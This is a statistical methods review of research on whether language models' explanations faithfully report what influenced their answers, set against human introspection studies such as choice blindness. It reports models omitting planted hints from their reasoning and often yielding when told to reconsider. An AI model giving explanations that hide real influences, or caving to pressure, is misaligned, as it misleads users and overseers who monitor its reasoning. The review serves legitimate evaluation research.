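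A shopper would have failed Sonnet 4's test if she had told Nisbett and Wilson's interviewers that she noticed the position of the stockings but chose by the knit. A gap between people and models could therefore depend on whether the researcher counts any mention of an influence or only mentions of it as a reason, so both samples need the same standard.

Comparisons between people and models also need comparable texts. Using keywords, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the instructions asked the models to think step by step and then give the final answer as a single letter. A model that followed them exactly would have no acknowledgements in its final answers. A shopper's spoken reasons were addressed to someone who had asked for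 them, so they aren't quite comparable to either a private chain of thought or a single letter.

### What one switch can show

Young ran each condition once, with the temperature set to zero. If that setting made the models fully deterministic, a change in the answer would prove that the added text caused it.

A shift toward the hinted answer would not prove that the hint's content caused it. When two options are nearly tied, an irrelevant sentence might also change the answer, and some of those changes would be to the hinted answer. An experimenter could estimate how many by adding irrelevant sentences of the same length and counting how often the model switches to the hinted answer.

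Temperature zero can also hide a hint's influence. Suppose a hint raises the probability of the target from 5% to 45%, while a rival option stays at 50%. Because the program always picks the most likely option at temperature zero, it gives the same answer with and without the hint, and the experimenter records no effect.

At higher temperatures, a single switch is weaker evidence. If the model chooses the target 20% of the time with or without the hint, it will still switch from another answer to the target in $0.8 \times 0.2 = 16\%$ of pairs. The test counts each of these pairs as influenced by the hint, and counts the explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint, even though the hint had no effect.

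Now suppose the hint raises the target's probability from 20% to 60%. Of 100 pairs, 60 will have a hinted answer that matches the target, and step 3 will discard 12 of them, leaving 48. Because the two runs are independent samples of one question, those 12 are a random subset of the 60, so step 3 doesn't selectively remove answers that the model would have given without the hint. The bounds from the group data therefore still apply, and the hint may account for as few as two-thirds of those 48.

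More samples do help when they show that the model rarely gives the target by itself. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the probabilities of the target without and with the hint. The hint accounts for at least

$$\frac{q_1 - q_0}{q_1} = 1 - \frac{q_0}{q_1}$$

of the hinted answers that match the target. At 2% and 60%, that is 97%. If half of the matching explanations mention the hint, the acknowledgement rate among answers that the hint caused then lies between 48% and 52%, whereas at 20% and 60% it could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. An experimenter who can resample should therefore choose questions on which the target almost never appears without the hint. People offer no such option, because one person's first answer says little about how often she would give it.

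### Reusing the random numbers

Reusing a model's random seed doesn't solve the problem, although it appears to show what a particular hinted sample would have been without the hint. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a program draws, so the experimenter could rerun the sample with the hint removed and the numbers unchanged.

The program can draw one number $U$ between 0 and 1 to choose between the target, X, and one alternative. If it always lists X first, it picks X when $U$ is below 0.2 without the hint and below 0.6 with it. The hint therefore changes the answer when $U$ is between 0.2 and 0.6, which is 40% of the samples. But the program could just as well list the more likely option first. Without the hint, X then comes second, and the program picks it when $U$ is above 0.8. With the hint, X comes first, and the program picks it when $U$ is below 0.6. With the same seeds,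 the hint now appears to move 60% of the samples to X and 20% away from it.

Both programs give the same probabilities, and no user could tell them apart. They differ only in what individual samples "would have been". They also reproduce the two extremes that were possible for a treated group of people. So a shared seed gives an answer about each sample, but that answer depends partly on how someone wrote the sampling code.

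Shared seeds still let another researcher reproduce a particular output, and they can make the average effect easier to estimate, depending on how the program orders the options. In this example, the difference between a hinted and an unhinted answer has a variance of 0.40 with independent draws. With shared seeds, the variance falls to 0.24 if the program always puts X first, but rises to 0.64 if it puts the more likely option first.

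Long explanations weaken the method further. Median reasoning length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens across the models Young tested. Once the hinted and unhinted texts differ by one token, the next random number applies to a different set of probabilities in each. If the hint changed one token choice in a hundred, the two texts would have less than a 1% chance of still matching after 500 tokens. Once they diverge, the final answers may be nearly as unrelated as if the seeds had been different. Young did fix a seed, but used temperature zero, where a seed should have no effect.

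The experimenter can get further by holding the text fixed instead. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took explanations that models wrote with a hint and pasted them after the same question without the hint. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability that the model chooses the target given question $x$ and explanation $c$, with $x_h$ and $c_h$ for the versions produced with the hint. They compared

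$$p(x_h, c) - p(x, c) \quad\text{and}\quad p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

The difference on the left is the effect of the hint when the explanation stays the same, and the one on the right is the effect of the changed explanation when the hint is absent. The model computes these probabilities directly, so the experimenter needs no random draws once she has the explanations.

When the hint came from a professor, the changed explanations raised the target's probability in all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions, even though none of the explanations mentioned the hint. The size of the increase varied a good deal. In Llama-3-8B, the explanation had a larger effect than the hint itself on two of the three sets, while in gemma-3-4b the hint had the larger effect on two. In the larger Qwen-3-32B, explanations written with a metadata hint made the target less likely.

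Zaman and Srivastava conclude that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Their results are evidence against the idea that models always settle on the answer first and add the explanation afterwards. But if faithfulness means reporting what influenced the answer, the explanations in this experiment are unfaithful. A doctor, for example, might be swayed by a sales representative and write notes that would persuade any colleague to prescribe the same drug. Her notes would be part of how the influence worked, but they would be unfaithful in this sense because they don't mention the sales representative.

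### Sixteen chances to mention the hint

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument rests on resampling. They suggest that a chain of thought may omit a hint because it has to compress a complicated computation into a short text. If so, further attempts should sometimes include it. They therefore drew 128 samples per question and measured *faithful@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ explanations acknowledges the hint. If $n$ of the 128 samples choose the hinted answer and $c$ of those acknowledge the hint, the estimate for that question is

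$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ explanations, picked without replacement from the $n$, all come from the $n - c$ that omit the hint. The final figure is an average over questions with at least 32 hinted answers (32 is the largest $k$ used), so it describes only questions on which the hint works fairly often.

With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. At $k = 32$, gemma-3-4b and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B exceeded 0.8 on every set of questions they answered. The other two hints were a metadata tag and black squares that marked the correct options in some worked examples and then the target in the real question. For most models, acknowledgement of these two hints barely grew with $k$. The exceptions were Llama-3.2-3B on one set of questions and Qwen-3-32B on both of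 its sets.

A score of 0.9 sounds like a very candid model. But if every explanation had an independent 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 would be

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

The same average can also give very different curves, depending on how the acknowledgements are spread over the questions:

| How often explanations acknowledge the hint | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ | $k=32$ |
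|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% of the time on every question | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 26% on half the questions, never on the rest | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always on 13% of the questions, never on the rest | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

A steep rise in faithful@k as $k$ grows shows that acknowledgement varies from sample to sample on the same question, and a flat line well above zero would show that it varies between questions. These cases match the two imaginary towns, with questions in place of residents. Young's single runs can't distinguish them. However, only the figure at $k = 1$ measures how often a model's explanations are faithful.

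Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that the metric cherry-picks lucky explanations. They reply that a steady increase fits incomplete explanations but not faithfulness that occurs at random. But a steady increase fits both, because the probability of at least one success never falls with more attempts, and it rises steadily in the table's first row, where each acknowledgement is pure chance. They also argue that randomness would produce similar growth for all hints, apart from differences in the base rate. Those differences are large. In their single runs at temperature zero, gemma-3-4b acknowledged the professor hint in 17% to 20% of switched cases and the metadata tag in less than 1%. On one set of questions, it acknowledged the tag in 10 of 2,282 cases. At that rate, chance alone would give a probability of only 0.07 at $k = 16$, so the curve would look almost flat.

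Scoring errors also accumulate across samples. Zaman and Srivastava checked their judge, a small OpenAI model, against their own reading of 100 explanations. It found acknowledgements in 11% of those that contained none, and it missed most of the real ones. If false alarms occurred at random in 11% of samples, a model that never acknowledged a hint would score 0.84 at $k = 16$. The curves for the metadata tag and the black squares are flat, so false alarms must have been much rarer there. They may have been common with the professor hint, because an explanation can mention the professor without giving his opinion as a reason. Missed acknowledgements have the opposite effect on the score, so the true curve could be higher or lower than the measured one.

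### Sixteen people, or one person asked sixteen times

Suppose 16 shoppers choose the right-most stockings because of their position. If 13% of such shoppers would acknowledge this, at least one will do so in about nine groups out of ten. We learn almost nothing about the other 15 from one shopper's acknowledgment, and nobody would describe the group as aware of its reasons because one member was.

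Suppose an interviewer asks a single shopper 16 times why she chose that pair, and the eleventh time she says she chose it because it was on the right. This reason was evidently available to her, so her first ten answers look incomplete. But the repeated questioning may have produced her acknowledgement, either because she had run out of other reasons or because she thought the interviewer wanted a different answer.

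Unlike a person asked the same question repeatedly, a model that starts each sample in a fresh context can't run out of reasons or react to being asked again. An acknowledgement in one sample of 16 is therefore better evidence that the model could have given that explanation in the others. This gives Zaman and Srivastava's case some support, but it is the most that faithful@k can provide. A model may be able to give an explanation simply because it is plausible. Maier's participants readily credited a hint that had not helped them, and a model that has read about experts and deference might mention the professor in samples where it would have chosen the target anyway.

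The 13% matters for a user who reads one explanation. A team monitoring a model could collect 16 explanations and would usually find one that mentions the hint. If the team didn't already know about the hint, it would still have to decide which of the 16 to believe.

### Comparing whole distributions

Some methods avoid the question of which samples a hint influenced. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give the example of a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman applying for a nursing job. In 100 trials, GPT-3.5 preferred the man 26% of the time. When the experimenters swapped only the genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender.

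The swap must have changed between 44% and 70% of the answers in favour of the older candidate. As in the stockings study, we don't need to know which answers changed, because every explanation left gender out. This is about the cleanest evidence resampling can provide, but only because the acknowledgement rate was zero.

A related design asks a question in both directions and takes its baseline from logic. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used it to look for unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether river A is longer than river B and, in a separate context, "yes" when asked whether B is longer than A. At least one answer is wrong, and something other than the rivers' lengths, such as a tendency to say yes, may have produced both. But a model that chose "yes" or "no" at random with equal probability would also give the same answer to both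 questions half the time. With repeated samples, the experimenter can estimate the probability of "yes" for each question and add the two. Random answers would give a sum of about 100%, while a sum of 160% would show a bias toward "yes", though not which samples it affected.

Matton and colleagues extend the comparison to every concept in a question, such as the candidates' ages or a patient's vital signs. They remove or change each concept, measure how much the distribution of answers changes, and count how often the explanations mention the concept. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two quantities, so a model scores well if its explanations usually cite the concepts that affect its answers. They drew 50 responses per question but used only 30 questions from each of two datasets because of the cost.

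Fifty responses give a noisy estimate for one question, so they fitted a hierarchical model, which estimates all the questions together. In the simplest version of this method, the estimate for question $i$ is

$$w\,\bar y_i + (1-w)\,\bar y, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/m},$$

where $\bar y_i$ is the question's own average over $m$ samples, $\bar y$ is the average over all questions, $\tau^2$ is the variance between questions and $s^2$ is the variance between samples of one question. With few samples, the estimate leans on the other questions. As $m$ grows, it relies on the question's own data. Matton and colleagues' version assumes that similar concepts, such as gender in several job questions, affect the answers by similar amounts, though not always in the same direction.

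On questions designed to elicit social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. These models are old, and the intervals are now more interesting than the scores. GPT-4o's 90% interval runs from 0.24 to 0.86, even though the experimenters collected 1,500 responses to the original questions and many more to the altered ones. The intervals overlap so much that the scores don't reliably rank the three models. Treating the responses as independent would have produced much narrower intervals from the same data.

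### Randomness as a ceiling

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid planted hints because they expect stronger models to stop following them, which would leave nothing to score. They ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model might diagnose a patient and explain why, for example. Another model then predicts the diagnosis for a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. If its accuracy is $a_0$ without the explanation and $a_1$ with it, the score is

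$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

This test has a counterpart to Nisbett and Wilson's observers. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. The model's own explanations had more predictive value in every family, but by only 1.7 to 4.3 points out of 30 or more. An explanation from a model in another family that reached the same answer therefore provided most of that value.

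If the model answers at random, the highest possible score is below 100%, because nobody can reliably predict its answers. Mayne and colleagues measured this limit by sampling two models repeatedly and imagining a predictor that always names the model's most likely answer. If that answer has an average probability of $\bar q$, the highest possible score is $(\bar q - a_0)/(1 - a_0)$.

| | Measured score | Ceiling | Share of the ceiling reached |
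|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 35.6% | 77.8% | 46% |
| gemma-3-27B | 34.9% | 91.0% | 38% |

Small amounts of randomness lower the ceiling a lot. For Qwen3-32B, $a_0$ was about 71%, so a ceiling of 77.8% implies that the model gave its usual answer about 94% of the time. The other 6% of answers lowered the ceiling by more than a fifth of the scale. The two models scored nearly the same, but Qwen3-32B came closer to its own ceiling.

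Dividing by the ceiling isn't always justified. A fully faithful explanation from an unpredictable model would mention that the answer could have been different. Mayne and colleagues never saw an explanation that did, and dividing would excuse that omission. They also point out that both models fall far short of their ceilings, so randomness can't account for most of what is missing.

Differences in consistency could account for much more of a gap between people and a model. Suppose people take the same test, the predictor is again right 71% of the time without explanations, and each person would repeat their usual answer only 85% of the time. Even if their explanations revealed everything knowable, people could score no higher than about 48%, while an equally faithful model as consistent as Qwen3-32B could reach 78%. That 30-point gap would come entirely from the difference in consistency,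 which a study that asked each person only once could not detect.

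## Choice blindness: fifty people and fifteen models

In choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they chose for one they rejected. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On 3 of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including suspicions they raised later, they detected at most 26% of the swaps.

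In the stockings study, the experimenter knew that position had influenced some shoppers but not which ones, whereas here the experimenter knows that everyone on a swapped trial is explaining a choice they didn't make. If a man picked a blonde woman, was handed the photograph of a dark-haired one, and says he chose her for her dark hair, the experimenter can conclude that his explanation is unfaithful without knowing what did attract him. Other explanations are less conclusive. "She has nice eyes" might describe either face, and some participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding.

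### Eighteen objections in 200 trials

Developers train chatbots partly on the judgments of people who compare pairs of replies. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave this job to 50 people recruited online. Each compared 20 pairs. For four of these, the next page showed only the rejected reply, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. People objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91.0% went undetected (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%).

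The 91% doesn't measure how often explanations were unfaithful, because only 42 of the 200 justifications (21%) drew on the content of the swapped-in reply. Another 69 drew on the reply the person had actually chosen and may have been faithful. Another 71 were too vague to trace ("Good response. I like it"). Language models did the initial coding, and two of them agreed on every detection. If both were runs of one model, their agreement shows only that the model is consistent, although explicit objections are easy to spot.

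The interval treats the 200 trials as independent, but they came from 50 people. Wu gives totals rather than each person's score. Since 39 people missed all four of their swaps, the other 11 made all 18 detections. The table shows the most even and the most uneven ways to divide those detections among the 11. These figures are calculated from the published totals and are not results in the paper.

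| | Most even split | Most uneven split |
|---|---|---|
| People who detected no swaps | 39 | 39 |
| One swap | 4 | 8 |
| Two swaps | 7 | 1 |
| Three swaps | 0 | 0 |
| All four swaps | 0 | 2 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Design effect | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Effective number of trials | 127 | 87 |
| 95% interval for undetected swaps | 84.7% to 94.8% | 83.1% to 95.4% |

The intraclass correlation comes from comparing $B$, which is four times the variance of the 50 people's detection rates, with $W$, the average variance among one person's own four trials:

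$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{B - W}{B + 3W}.$$

In the even split, $B$ is 0.130 and $W$ is 0.067. In the uneven split, they are 0.191 and 0.047. With four trials per person, the design effect is $1 + 3 \times \mathrm{ICC}$, and the effective number of trials is 200 divided by the design effect.

The corrected interval is up to 50% wider than the published one. This is a mild correction compared with those for popular model evaluations, where Anthropic reports that allowing for related questions can more than triple the standard error. However the data are split, people failed to object to more than four-fifths of the swaps. But a claim about people rather than trials has a sample of 50. Of those people, 78% missed all four swaps, with an interval of 65% to 87%.

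All 18 detections came from 11 of the 50 people. If the detections had fallen at random among the 200 trials, about 16 people would have made at least one, and the chance of 11 or fewer doing so is about 1 in 2,300. Wu calls the effect uniform because the other 39 people missed everything, but that number is better evidence that the effect varied from person to person.

### Noticing and speaking up

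Clustered detections don't have to come from stable differences between people. Johansson and colleagues warned that anyone who catches one swap becomes suspicious and starts looking for others, so they repeated their analysis without the trials that followed each person's first detection. The interval needs correcting in either case, because each person's trials are dependent. But the totals can't show whether the clustering comes from suspicion after a first detection or from stable differences between people.

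Other experiments suggest that Wu's range for the ICC is realistic. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports how many people detected zero, one, two or three swaps. For the 60 people who saw neutral faces, the counts were 27, 13, 12 and 8, which gives an ICC of about 0.39. When the same people saw sad faces, the ICC was about 0.13. Both figures include swaps that people identified only in a later interview.

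Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, challenge the idea that people are blind to the swaps. They had 41 people choose between photographs on a screen and swapped eight choices for each person. Ten people never objected, eight objected every time, and the rest objected to some, more often as the experiment went on. Overall, participants objected to 56% of the swaps. But when the experimenters explained the trick afterwards and asked which pairs they had manipulated, people picked out 84% of them and wrongly named few others. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned.

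The published means and standard deviations imply an ICC of about 0.57 for objecting and 0.16 for picking out the swaps later. People evidently differed much more in whether they spoke up than in whether they noticed. Of the ten who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for those pictures. These people had noticed the swaps, but their explanations were still unfaithful.

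Something similar probably happened in Wu's study. Nine of the 39 people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end, so it would be safer to call the 91% unreported than undetected.

### What the models' intervals count

Wu also tested fifteen models from eight providers, among them GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each model chose the better reply in each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. The next message misstated the choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A", after the model had chosen B) and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models each accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

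In a further condition, Wu had the models give a label without reasoning as their first answer. Acceptance of false attributions rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six still detected nearly all of them. The abstract presents a rise from near zero to over 50% as the effect of removing the reasoning, but that figure describes only DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

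Wu calculated each model's interval with the same formula as the human one, again from about 200 trials. Cohere's Command-A had fewer because content moderation blocked 31% of its trials. For a rate of 33.0%, the interval runs from about 27% to 40%. Each model judged each pair only once, so there is no clustering to correct.

But the model's interval accounts for far less variation than the human one, even though both have the same label and the same number of trials. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as draws from a larger, unseen population. On that view, a model's interval indicates how much its rate might have changed if Wu had drawn a different 200 pairs. It can't reflect differences between individuals, because only one individual took part. The human trials involved 50 people and pairs drawn at random from a pool of 300, so the corrected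 human interval allows for the choice of both people and pairs.

### What a run at temperature zero measures

Wu ran the models at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most likely next token. Suppose that a reply comes down to one choice between accepting the false attribution and objecting to it, and that the model accepts on item $i$ with probability $p_i$ at ordinary settings. Over $k$ items, the acceptance rate at temperature zero is

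$$r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\!\left[p_i > \tfrac12\right] \quad\text{rather than}\quad \bar p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i .$$

The first expression is the share of items on which the model is more likely to accept than not. A model that would accept each false attribution 40% of the time scores 0%, and one that would accept each 60% of the time scores 100%. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that a model should be evaluated on its entire distribution over outputs, which decoding at temperature zero reduces to a single point.

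A person's response to a swap is more like a single random draw, so the human 91% is closer to an average of probabilities. Sampling the models at an ordinary temperature would have made their rates more comparable with it, without reducing precision. Didenko and colleagues cite an example of Miller's in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the variance from 1/12 to 1/4. These are the variances of probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, before and after each is rounded to 0 or 1. A single draw per item at temperature 1 also has a variance of 1/4, but averaging more draws per item brings it down towards 1/12, whereas repeating a deterministic run leaves it at 1/4.

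The score at temperature zero still limits what the average can be. Items that count as accepted have probabilities between 1/2 and 1, and the rest have probabilities between 0 and 1/2, so

$$\frac{r}{2} \le \bar p \le \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

A model that scores 1.5% could have an average acceptance probability from about 1% to 51%, and one that scores 33.0% could have one from about 17% to 67%. The extremes are unlikely because they would require a great many near-ties, but Wu's single runs can't rule them out.

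Single runs also cannot show how strongly a model preferred its first choice. Wu found that models accepted false attributions more often when their preference was "weak", but "weak" here means that the preference disagreed with the human label in the dataset. An experimenter who repeated the first question 100 times could distinguish a model that chose B 51 times from one that chose it 99 times.

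Some models may not have run at temperature zero. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that some reasoning models don't accept the setting, and *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) notes that each response from such a model is a single random draw. If this applied to DeepSeek-R1 or the other reasoning model in Wu's study, that model's rate would estimate $\bar p$, while the other models' rates would estimate $r$.

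### Which comparisons survive

Counting each model as one person gives fifteen cases to compare with the 50 people. The totals imply that at most three of the 50 caught three or more of their four swaps. Even the most accepting model did not accept two-thirds of its false attributions, so all fifteen would rank near the top of the human group. This ranking holds even though four trials measure each person only roughly and the scoring differed slightly. A model's reply could be scored as ambiguous, while anything short of an explicit objection from a person counted as a missed swap.

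A model can rank high without having firm preferences. In another condition, Wu reported the choice correctly but told the model that the other reply was much better and that it should reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received this version without a coding error, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time.

If the fifteen models are a sample of language models, the sample is small and its members are related. Meta and Alibaba supplied three each, and DeepSeek, Google and Mistral two each. The published ranges put the models' average acceptance rate between 3.6% and 12.2%. All fifteen scored far below the human 91%, which is good evidence that models of this kind usually do so on this test, but weaker evidence than one might expect from 3,000 trials. Even if the eight providers were independent random draws, finding this result for all eight would be compatible with a true share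 of providers as low as 63%. The evidence for the claim about removing the reasoning is weaker still. Of the five significant changes, four were rises and one was a fall, and five coin tosses give a split at least as uneven 3 times in 8.

If each model is a distribution, its score describes that model at temperature zero on pairs like these. Even with the worst rounding, the models' average acceptance rates would be lower than people's. Allowing for the choice of items as well, the most accepting model's average could be about 70%, which is below the 83% at the bottom of the corrected human interval. The scores don't establish the size of the difference or the order of the models. The model that scored 33.0% could have a lower average than one that scored 1.5%.

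### The record in the context

All these comparisons use scores from two different tasks. The people saw false evidence of what they had chosen and could check it only against their memories. The models received a false statement about their choice while their first answer was still in the context. A fair equivalent for people would be to hand them a signed note of their choice, misquote it, and see whether they objected. Wu describes a pilot in which DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false attributions, and acknowledges that this setting reduces detection to retrieving text from the context. The bare-label condition removed the reasons but left the label in the context.

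Kumaran and colleagues found in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer it can see. This tendency disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to a different model. The model then changed its mind 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. Some of the objections in Wu's study may therefore reflect a tendency to favour any answer labelled as the model's own.

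The visible record could account for most of the difference between 91% and 1.5%, whether we count people, models or items. The choice of unit changes the width of an interval and the population it covers, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

An experimenter could instead alter the record itself, as Lindsey did on a small scale in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Lindsey placed a word in the model's own turn, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually replied that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey added a representation of that word to the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it processes text) at an earlier point, the model said the word was intentional.

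To match Wu's human study, the experimenter would use the same pairs that the people judged and replace the model's recorded choice and reasons with a choice of the other reply. The tasks would still differ, because a person keeps a memory of her choice that the experimenter can't edit, while rewriting the context replaces nearly all the information the model has about its choice.

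## Reported and actual decision weights: one model choosing for a hundred characters

Researchers studying stockbrokers compared the weights each person reported with the weights estimated from many of that person's decisions. This method requires neither a planted hint nor a misstated choice. For example, a woman choosing between flats might say that she cares twice as much about size as about noise. If her choices show the opposite, her report is inaccurate, and the comparison measures by how much.

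The estimate usually comes from logistic regression. Let $d_i$ be the difference between options A and B on attribute $i$, divided by that attribute's range so that square feet and decibels are comparable. With five attributes, the regression finds the weights $w_i$ that best predict the choices through

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_5 d_5)}}.$$

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the actual decision weights and the reported ones. Researchers can calculate it separately for each individual or once for everybody's weights together, and the results can be very different.

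### Random preferences for Macbeth and Thor

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, applied this method to two OpenAI models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the July 2024 version of GPT-4o-mini. They gave 100 characters one kind of decision each. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the experimenters drew a weight for each attribute at random from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The experiment then had four steps:

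1. Fine-tune each model (train it further) on 50 example choices per character. The examples never state the weights.
2. Have the model make 50 new choices for each character, each in a fresh context, and estimate its actual weights from them.
3. Show it ten more decisions per character, again in fresh contexts. Ask how heavily it is weighting each attribute instead of asking for a choice, and average the ten reports.
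4. Correlate the reported weights with the actual ones.

The models learned the preferences well, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 between the intended weights and those estimated from their choices. Their reports correlated with the actual weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the same models' correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have worked out the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the context.

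Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This "introspection training" raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlation for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

The highest correlation observed in people, according to the paper, is about 0.80, which suggests that the models report their weights about as accurately as people do. A summary by the same team, *Self-interpretability* (2025), gives about 0.75 as the upper bound of human accuracy in such tasks.

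### Where the human 0.80 comes from

The human figure comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Each participant made 100 choices between options with nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered. Two studies used hypothetical homes to rent, and another used real films. Morris and colleagues correlated each participant's nine reported weights with their nine actual weights, then averaged the correlations. They also fitted a regression to all participants' weights at once.

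| | Homes, study 1A | Homes, study 1B | Films, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average of individual correlations | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Regression slope across all weights | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The 0.80 figure is an average of within-person correlations from one of three studies. It isn't an upper bound, since the other study of homes gave 0.86 and individual correlations ranged from perfect to worse than chance. It still surprised the field, because 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44.

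About half the participants in the studies of homes chose by a single attribute. They could score 1.0 just by naming it, and most did. Each of Plunkett's characters had five random weights, so the model never had such an easy task.

Plunkett and colleagues calculated their correlations differently, by putting all 500 weights, five from each of 100 characters, into one regression with no term for the character. The closest figure for humans is the regression slope in the table, although in that regression the relationship could also vary by person and by attribute.

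### How pooling changes the answer

An invented example shows how much the two calculations can differ. It has two characters with three attributes each, and the table gives two ways of misreporting the same actual weights.

| | Actual weights | Reports with the right sign but the wrong order | Reports with the right order but the wrong level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macbeth | 40, 60, 80 | 80, 60, 40 | −20, 0, 20 |
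| Thor | −80, −60, −40 | −40, −60, −80 | −20, 0, 20 |
| Correlation within each character | | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correlation over all six weights | | 0.86 | 0.26 |

In the third column, the reports correctly show that Macbeth wants more of everything and Thor wants less, but they reverse the order of importance. Capturing the difference between the characters raises the pooled score. In the last column, the reports get each character's order and spacing right but miss the difference between the characters, so the pooled score is low. The perfect score within each character overstates the reports' accuracy, because one reported weight for each character has the wrong sign.

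In general, the pooled correlation combines two others:

$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\eta_x \eta_y}\; r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-\eta_x)(1-\eta_y)}\; r_{\text{within}}.$$

Here $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$ are the shares of variance in the actual and reported weights that lie between characters. $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the characters' average weights, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between deviations from those averages.

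When each character has five independent random weights, about a fifth of the variance in the weights is between characters. If the same fraction holds for the reported weights, the pooled correlation is $0.2\,r_{\text{between}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{within}}$. GPT-4o-mini's pooled correlation of 0.75 after introspection training would then imply a within-character correlation of 0.69 if the reports correlated perfectly with the differences between characters, and 0.94 if they were uncorrelated with them. The human figure of 0.80 is between these two values.

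Even that range isn't quite for the right quantity, because characters with widely spread weights count for more in $r_{\text{within}}$ than in a simple average of 100 correlations. Reporting the wrong overall size for a character's weights can also lower a pooled correlation, but it doesn't affect a correlation within one character. The training examples revealed the ratios between a character's weights but not their size, because the character always picked the higher-scoring option and would have made the same choices with weights of 10 and 20 as with weights of 50 and 100.

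### Is Macbeth a person, a condition or an item?

Macbeth can more reasonably be counted as a respondent than a persona that exists only in a prompt, because training gave him preferences that differ from Thor's and his name links his choices to his reports. But unlike Morris's participants, all 100 characters depend on one network for their reports, so they could share the same errors. A habit of overstating the importance of price, for example, could affect every character who buys something.

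Macbeth also chose only between condos, and Thor never did, so if the model reported Macbeth's weights more accurately than Thor's, the reason could be the character or the product. The names may hardly matter, since the team's summary mentions similar results from later experiments that dropped the characters and told the model how to make its own choices.

The characters aren't really conditions either. A condition is something whose effect the experimenter wants to measure, such as introspection training. Nobody had a hypothesis about any particular character, such as Macbeth, and treating the characters as fixed conditions would limit the findings to these 100 combinations of character and product.

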